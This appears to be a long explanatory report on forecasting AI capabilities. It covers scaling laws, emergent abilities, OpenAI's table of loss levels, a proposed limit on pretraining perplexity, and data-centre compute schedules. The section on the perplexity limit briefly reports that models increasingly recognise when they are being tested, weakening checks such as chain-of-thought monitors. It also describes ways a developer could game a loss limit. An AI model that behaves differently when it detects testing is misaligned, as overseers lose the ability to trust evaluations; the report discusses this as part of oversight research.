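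The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues found that one set of training data looked better than another on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. Details of the test also matter. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

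The 39% figure probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a regular S-curve could count as a failure. Some trends may also have been hidden because the models' losses were too similar. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend among models with a narrow range of losses and a clearer one among models with a wider range. Their data came from only two research projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may solve some of these problems.

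*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) identifies one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 10%, but also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 4% to 12%. The loss falls, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

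They measured this with five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% once they took the wrong answers into account, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, which is one reason to trust a forecast of a broad index more than a forecast for a single test. The explanation doesn't apply directly to tests that require a model to write its own answer or a working program.

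In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) responded to such findings by estimating the score that 98% of models at a given level of pretraining compute do not exceed, rather than the average score. A developer can use this upper limit to estimate how well a model could perform with good later training. Using about 5,000 existing evaluations and over 2,000 new ones, they fitted an S-curve to the scores of models from one period and checked it against those from the next.

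For newer models, the share at or below the line differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues restricted this check to levels of compute that both periods had in common. They showed that the relation lasts for some months, but did not test whether it extends to the larger training runs that a forecast of frontier models must cover.

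The main exception was mathematics, where the limit kept rising. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, they estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Someone in 2022 who knew a future model's exact size would still have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

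### Reasoning training

Reasoning training has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring them (a GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share it solved followed

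pass rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s),

where *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *R*_max the ceiling, *C* the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *s* the steepness. In their best recipe *s* was about 2. With that value, the model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain while compute grows only ninefold. In pretraining, a ninefold increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

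Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000, which it matched closely. On a larger model, they successfully extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These are real predictions, but they cover at most a tripling of compute, with the recipe, the model and the training problems unchanged.

Changing the recipe often moved the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, whereas three runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write longer reasoning slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some recipes that were ahead with little compute fell behind with more.

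A new form of scaling is particularly hard to extrapolate at the beginning, because early results reveal almost nothing about the ceiling. For example, with *s* = 2, one recipe might gain 40 percentage points in total and reach its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while another gains 80 points and reaches its midpoint at 14,100. After 2,000 GPU-hours, both have gained between 1.5 and 1.6 points. No experiment with ordinary noise could tell them apart, though the second recipe will eventually gain twice as much. Khatri and colleagues could estimate the ceiling because their data already reached the part where the curve bends.

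Compute for reasoning training also grew unusually fast because developers started from a small base. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it was 3.75% of pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI increased its reasoning-training compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. From 3.75%, a developer can increase this compute about 27-fold before it equals the pretraining budget. A forecaster who extends the gains of the first two years assumes that this rapid growth will last and that models will stay on what may have been the steep part of the curve. Predicting a date for the slowdown is equally risky, because a larger model, a better recipe or new training problems can raise the ceiling.

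### Inference compute

Scaling laws for inference compute describe how much a trained model's work improves when it runs for longer. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 tasks in ten categories, using agents that spend hours on research and engineering tasks, run their own solutions and revise them. In the paper's formula, each doubling of running time multiplies the odds of the score (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by a constant that depends on the model and the kind of task.

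The study fitted the formula to the earlier part of each run, such as the first 8 of 12 hours, and predicted the rest. The typical error was 2.31 points on a scale of 100, compared with 3.10 points when assuming that the scores would stop rising, though the scores had little room to change in the time that remained. The study tested the formula only on later hours of the same models' runs, so it offers no direct evidence about new models.

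The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the end of the first interval and the end of the run, but the share of models improving on the average task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Models with similar early scores can also diverge later, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. A comparison with a short time limit could therefore miss an advance that appears only in long runs, and a laboratory could seem to make a capability jump by raising the limit, without training a new model.

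### Do scaling laws imply diminishing returns?

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that scale alone is no longer the path to artificial general intelligence. The paper bases this on an S-curve of MMLU-Pro accuracy against training compute, on which a model needs about 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 90% and 5.6 times as much to reach 95%. Accuracy rises at a rate of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one point beyond 10²⁷.

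The curve is weak evidence because Shukla anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and an S-curve can pass exactly through almost any two points. The note's summary figure of 1–2 points per tenfold increase also doesn't match its own values of 12 and 3. Shukla also uses Hoffmann's exponent for model size, 0.34, as the exponent for compute, which should be 0.155, or 0.178 with the corrected fit. This mistake weakens the case for a wall, because with an exponent of 0.34, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 54% instead of about a third.

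A more basic problem is that any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten, however much the models improve. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to slow. An improvement from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it halves the errors, from an average of one in every 10 tasks to one in every 20. The time horizon has no maximum. While scores on older tests were levelling off, models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it.

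Still, the loss formula supports part of Shukla's conclusion. When errors are rare, Fogelson and colleagues' formula makes the error rate nearly proportional to the reducible loss. Halving the error rate through more pretraining alone takes about 90 times the compute with the 2022 fit and 49 times with the corrected one. Cutting it tenfold, roughly the step from 90% to 99% accuracy, takes between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute, which no developer will have in the next few years. If the formula is even roughly right for such tests, larger pretraining runs can't have been the main source of recent progress, and better algorithms, reasoning training and inference compute must have contributed much of it.

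An older forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, went wrong in this way. In its data, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. Extending the curve gave about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. By the time CSET published the forecast, the record was already higher, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

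## Why can steady scaling produce sudden abilities?

A model's loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears within one generation, and researchers have two good explanations. Long tasks need many correct steps, so a small gain in reliability per step can turn almost certain failure into likely success. Loss is also an average over many separate skills, and a model can learn one of them abruptly with almost no effect on the average. Researchers still disagree about how many of the recorded leaps come from changes inside the model and how many come from the way people score the answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss itself as a warning of new abilities. The evidence supports only a weak version of that idea, because a falling loss means that new abilities may appear but doesn't show which ones.

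### The first catalogue of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plots results for five model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, against training compute. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near zero or near random guessing and then rose steeply.

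The thresholds differed between model families. GPT-3 models began to succeed at short arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, beat chance. Asking a model to write out its reasoning, the technique that later produced reasoning models, also began to help only at around 10²³ FLOP, so someone who had tested it only on small models would have dismissed it.

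Each model family came in only a few sizes, so some of the steepness may come from gaps in the data. GPT-3, for instance, had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a gradual rise within that gap would look like a leap. Wei's team also noticed that small models gave increasing probability to the correct answers while their scores remained flat. The team did not know how to use this to predict the size at which a score would rise sharply.

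### Does the scoring create the leap?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built on that observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%. If only a fully correct number counts, its score rises from 3% to 17% and then 59%. If each correct digit earns partial credit, its score rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, which would not look like emergence.

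"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. When GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden improvement became a smooth one. A larger set of test problems also showed that small models sometimes gave fully correct answers, which a small set had been too coarse to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model prefers the correct option. The paper also produced apparent emergence on purpose in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

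*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* shows that a sharp curve is poor evidence of a sharp change inside a model, though it doesn't claim that real emergence is impossible. For a user, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one, since a program with one wrong character may not run and a proof with one false step proves nothing. One reply in a forum discussion of the paper quotes the objection that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of newspaper text. People cared about what it could do that earlier models couldn't. A smooth score helps with forecasting only if somebody has already thought of the task and knows how to give partial credit for it.

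### Thresholds that survive smooth scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and tested them on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained for longer and another was larger and trained for less time.

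Du's team found that scores on some benchmarks improved steadily as loss fell. On four others, which covered school and university knowledge and arithmetic word problems, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. For two of these four, the team also tried smooth scores, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct option, and the threshold remained. This is the best evidence against the view that harsh scoring explains every sudden jump.

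It's less clear what the models learned at the threshold. To do well on a multiple-choice test, a model has to know the subject and also match its answer to the right letter. A model that can't yet match answers to letters will give each letter about the same probability, however much it knows, so even a smooth score will stay flat. The loss threshold of 2.2 also comes from one mixture of training text and one tokenizer. Lourie's team found that measuring loss on different text can reverse which of two training sets looks better, so we shouldn't expect the same threshold in other setups.

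Wu and Lo (2025) grouped test questions by difficulty and found that a flat average can hide two opposite trends. On easy questions, scores first rose with scale and then dipped, while on hard ones they first fell and then recovered. The two trends cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began to improve again, and then the average rose sharply. A forecaster who looked at the groups separately could have seen scores changing before the average jumped.

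Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or didn't, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to learn it, and this likelihood could rise gradually with size even though any single run seemed to show a sudden jump or a failure. If the result holds for frontier models, which nobody has shown, the date of a new ability would depend partly on luck, because developers can't afford dozens of full-size training runs.

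### Long tasks magnify small gains

The formula for answers whose tokens must all be right has a counterpart for tasks with *n* steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability

P = pⁿ.

It reaches even odds when pⁿ = 0.5, so the longest task with even odds has

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% reliability per step, this is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. Someone who checks single steps sees an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model can now complete tasks ten times as long.

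The following table assumes that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Errors per step | Steps at even odds | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 0.03% |
| 2% | 34 | 2% |
| 1% | 69 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 61% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 78% |

The middle column doubles with each model, just as a steady trend in METR's time horizon would. The last column reflects the same steady progress, but it stays near zero for two models and then climbs from 2% to 61% over the next three. Someone who needs a 200-step job done will see the ability appear suddenly, and someone with a 2,000-step job will wait roughly three more generations to see the same jump.

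Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by measuring how long models can carry out instructions that require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers, then named some of the words at each turn. The model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step perfectly, so a one-step test would have shown no benefit from extra size, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns.

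The simple formula assumes that errors are independent, but here they were not. Models became less accurate as the task went on, and they made more new mistakes when the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation. Making the models larger did not fix this on its own, but having them reason before each answer did. In a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 a little over 400.

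Models that correct their own errors can complete much longer tasks. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps end in a lasting error. It can then complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. A training method that teaches models to check their work could therefore cause a real jump on long tasks. This may partly explain the gains of reasoning models in 2024, though no study has separated the effect of self-correction from their other advantages.

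Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in 2025 that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human task time. Under that assumption, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap was wider for Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizons were about 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%. Some steps in real tasks are much harder than others, and a model that can't do one of them will fail however reliable it is on the rest. Compounding explains how models become able to complete long tasks, but it explains little about a task that depends on one new idea.

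### Many separate skills in one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for the missing skills. Their model starts from three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills, and a network either has a given skill or lacks it.
2. A few skills are useful very often and most are useful rarely, with frequencies that follow a power law.
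3. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and a larger network or more data makes room for more of them.

The remaining loss then comes from tokens that require skills the network has not learned. Suppose the share of tokens that require the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to *k*^(−1.5). After learning 1,000 skills, the network still lacks the right skill for 2.4% of tokens, and after 2,000, for 1.7%. This share keeps falling along a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill all at once.

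In this example, the next skill after the first 1,000 matters for only one token in about 83,000. If learning it reduces the loss on each of those tokens by 2, the overall loss falls by 0.000024, which no ordinary measurement would detect. Yet the skill might be the one a user has been waiting for, or the last of several that a valuable task requires. Skills that arrive later are rarer still and reduce the overall loss even less.

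Michaud's team demonstrated the idea with an artificial problem made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the total loss still fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is more mixed. The loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, while the loss on others declined gradually. Predicting the tokens that improved gradually may require several skills at once, or real skills may not be all-or-nothing.

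At least one sudden change inside language models is well documented. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, develop a mechanism for copying patterns from earlier in the same text within a short stretch of early training. As it forms, the models become much better at using earlier text, and the loss curve shows a small bump. That skill is useful almost everywhere in text. A mechanism useful only for some rare kind of mathematical argument would probably leave no such bump.

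### OpenAI's list of loss levels

The two mechanisms explain why new abilities can appear while the curve stays smooth. Whether the height of the curve can show when to expect them is a separate question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is the most ambitious answer so far. It reports the log-perplexities of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training.

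Pachocki thinks important new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that prompts and later training bring them out. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. He links each later step to a level of loss.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
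| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | from 45% | new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further new abilities, of unknown kind |

The probabilities in the middle column follow from the losses and show that these models differ little by this measure. The value near 50% in the last row has no special meaning.

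Pachocki says that OpenAI had been testing its models on open math problems for more than a year, and that solutions began to arrive one after another once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks a similar change is plausible in deep learning research, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that it could bring an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining. He expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he doesn't know which ones and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

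Loss also began falling faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five to six months, compared with about three to four years at the old rate.

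gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, explains the break without assuming a lasting change of pace. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model of about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If so, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research, and then used computing power that had been waiting. Pachocki likewise credits mostly long-term research and compute, and AI's own contributions only to a smaller extent. A backlog can produce a jump in loss, but once the developer has used it up, the steep line has no reason to continue.

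Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still yields gains, and wishes OpenAI had plotted them against training compute. Such a plot would help show whether the improvement came mainly from larger runs, which would put the 2026 models on the old curve of loss against compute, or partly from better methods, which would put them below it.

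### Does a loss level predict an ability?

Pachocki chose the loss levels in his table after seeing what the models could do. Loss has fallen for years while abilities have grown, so any new ability will coincide with some level of loss, just as it will coincide with some calendar date. The table would be much better evidence if someone had written down beforehand that mathematical discoveries would begin at 0.76. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Even his forecast for 0.68–0.70 is hard to disprove, because frontier models have lately gained a notable new ability every few months.

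Reasoning training, which produced the best-supported jump of recent years, is the clearest counterexample to loss as a general guide to capability. Pachocki acknowledges that it greatly improved what models could do without lowering the loss of their base models. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best ECI score rose by 24 points, but the first of METR's two lines implies that loss fell by only about 0.05, less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

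The opposite happened in 2026. Loss began to fall seven times as fast, but Epoch's September estimate of the ECI trend was still 14 points a year, about the same as before. This isn't a decisive test, because a better base model may need months of further training before its abilities show, and the ECI also includes other developers' models. The leap in mathematics that year fits Pachocki's account better. But the model at 0.76 may have differed from its predecessors in reasoning training and inference compute as well as loss, and Pachocki doesn't separate these effects.

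The conclusions one can draw also depend on the data. OpenAI's own code is a sensible choice for judging whether a model will help OpenAI's engineers, but it's a narrow sample of what models do. Pachocki concedes that it would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on a different kind of data. A newer model might predict the code better simply because its training data includes more recent software libraries and conventions. This would lower its loss without making it better at mathematics.

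Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. A change of tokenizer may be one cause, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text differently. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicts the code overall equally well. That rise would be more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, some progress between 2023 and 2025 could be missing from the chart, which would make the later drop look more abrupt. But a change in 2024 can't by itself explain a fall among later models that all shared one tokenizer. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the doubt, because it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

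A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers, even on the same questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that when a new model is more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match. For example, a model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A model that answers 85% correctly but is always 99% confident has a higher loss, 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. Large base models are usually better calibrated than the second model, so this case is possible but not typical.

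Lewis's objection that capability measures lack equal intervals also applies to loss. Pachocki similarly expects that as models approach the irreducible loss, whose level for OpenAI's code is unknown, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in ability. The separate-skills model predicts this too. If this happens, loss will become less informative just as the abilities become more important, because increasingly large differences in what models can do will correspond to tiny differences in average loss.

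A fairer test of whether loss determines latent ability may now be possible. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss does determine latent ability, the two models should perform about equally well after comparable further training. Any remaining difference would show how much ability depends on factors other than loss. One pair of models could not settle the question, but other developers could add to the comparison.

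### A limit on loss

Pachocki also wants to use perplexity to control the pace of development. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models get better at recognising when they are being tested. The news site PYMNTS noted that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

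Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Setting a limit is harder than forecasting a base model's strength because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can make the model much stronger.

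In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, though worse than some alternatives. They consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build better models despite the limit. They also point out that a developer could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains one, so its log-perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but would find a strange tokenizer or a different training objective harder to judge.

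The most relevant objection for a forecaster is that a limit could itself cause a jump, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while it was in force. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and the limit lasts sixteen. The first developer to train without it could then apply a fourfold efficiency gain at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer to restrict algorithmic research too. They still favour the limit because the delay provides more time, and because the limit may do lasting good if developers relax it gradually.

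### Forecasting a particular ability

For a task they can already describe, researchers have better tools than a loss threshold for predicting when the ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do. This made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual, and using more examples lowered that scale further. The researchers could use this shift to estimate the scale at which models would succeed without the extra training. On well-known benchmarks, the method could predict success for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those in the study.

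That is a short distance, and the method needs examples of the task. Partial credit and counts of correct steps have the same limitation, because someone must first decide what to measure. They would have been useful for arithmetic in 2022, and they may be useful today for a company that knows exactly which 200-step job it wants to automate. The abilities that Pachocki expects at 0.68 to 0.70 have no test yet. A developer whose next base model approaches that range has a reason to test it more widely before release, but can't tell from the number alone whether any breakthrough would be in biology, law, robotics or another field.

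## When will the next large increases in compute arrive?

Data centres under construction should bring two large increases in training compute. By late 2026 several sites should each have about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. Models trained on a whole site of this size should appear mostly in 2027. Sites more than three times as powerful should open around the end of 2027, and models trained on them should follow from about mid-2028 into 2029. Forecasters disagree about whether growth can continue at this pace until 2030, and the main doubts are about electricity and money. Developers can hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, so the public may see the effect of new hardware later than the construction dates would lead them to expect.

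### What makes training compute grow

Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or running them for longer. Most of the growth since 2018 has come from using more chips.

Recent measurements give a rough breakdown of growth in compute. The record for electrical power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Better chips account for the difference. The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

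| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More electricity, mainly for more chips | 2.3 |
| More computing per unit of electricity | 1.4 |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 |
| All three together | about 4.6 |

The total agrees well with the long-run rate, but this is partly luck, since the periods differ and the figure for computing capacity comes from only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch varied those points within their likely errors, estimated growth in capacity ranged from a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year.

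Training compute growing by a factor of 4.6 a year increases tenfold in 18 months. If training runs stop getting longer, growth falls to a factor of 3.3 a year. If developers also stop using more electricity, growth comes only from better chips, and a tenfold increase takes almost seven years.

### From a data centre to a model

The compute that a site can put into one model is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

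Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chips each have a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 450,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would therefore use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The formula works well for a run whose details are public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch's figure for the model.

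The run in the example would use nearly 200 times as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, estimates that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two of the largest models trained in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. The example run would use about 13 times that. By the loss formula, this 13-fold increase would remove roughly a third of the remaining reducible loss.

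The result changes in proportion to each assumption. If the developer keeps half of the site for other work, the run shrinks to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it uses the whole site for nine months and calculates with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, the run grows to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An estimate of the model's training compute based only on the number of chips can therefore be several times too high or too low.

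### The build schedule to 2030

In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the sites that had held the record for computing capacity and those it expected to hold it next. The table shows some of them. The last column uses the assumptions of the worked example (the whole site, 100 days, 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers), so it shows what each site could train, not what its users plan to train.

| Date | Site | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 100-day run (FLOP) |
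|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI, earlier xAI) | 0.10 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 0.37 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 0.69 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2027, projected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |
| November 2027, projected | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
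| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch also expected Meta's Prometheus site and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100-equivalents in October and November 2026. Several competitors should therefore be able to make the next large increase in compute at about the same time.

Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and news since October fits this. In a 6 November report, Epoch still treated Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre and put Huawei's Horinger site in China at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

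The ranking by electricity is different. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), also of 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle's chips do less computing per watt. The data center estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

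Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned capacity, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch had earlier forecast that it would be complete by September 2027, so the date has slipped by at least half a year. New Carlisle, Hyperion and OpenAI's site in New Mexico should each reach between 1,600 and 2,000 megawatts in 2028.

Companies have announced much larger projects. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta designed Hyperion for 5 gigawatts, of which 2 should be ready by 2030. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). On 27 November Elon Musk named a proposed Arizona site of up to 6 gigawatts Colossus 3 (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center*, 2026). Arizona's attorney general had already asked the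 county to delay a vote on the site planned for 9 December. Epoch counts a planned site only once construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, and forecasts of when future models will arrive should use an equally strict standard.

Training and testing add a further delay. SpaceXAI opened its first large site, Colossus 1, in September 2024 and released Grok 3 five months later, but Nesov thinks the delay is usually longer. In his view, the first models to make full use of 2024's clusters appeared only in late 2025, and were probably Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One reason for the delay is that a developer must also run the finished model for millions of users, and a very large model is slow and expensive on chips that share too little memory. Google's Ironwood chips, which arrived in 2026, handle such models well, but Nesov doesn't expect enough of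 Nvidia's equivalent, Rubin Ultra, until late 2028 or 2029.

He concluded that Google and Anthropic would take the next step in scale around the turn of 2027, while OpenAI would still be catching up with the models those two companies had in late 2025. OpenAI's capability record in September 2026 doesn't fit this conclusion well, although better training methods could explain it. If a site takes 5 to 15 months to produce a model, the late-2026 sites should do so between the end of 2026 and early 2028, and Hyperion between mid-2028 and spring 2029.

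### Why compute arrives in steps

Growth of 3.3 times a year is an average across many building projects, each of which adds capacity in large steps. In Epoch's schedule, Google's Goodnight site goes from 250,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 to 2 million in October 2027. Chips also come in generations, so a site that waits for the next generation may receive no new chips for months and then hundreds of thousands.

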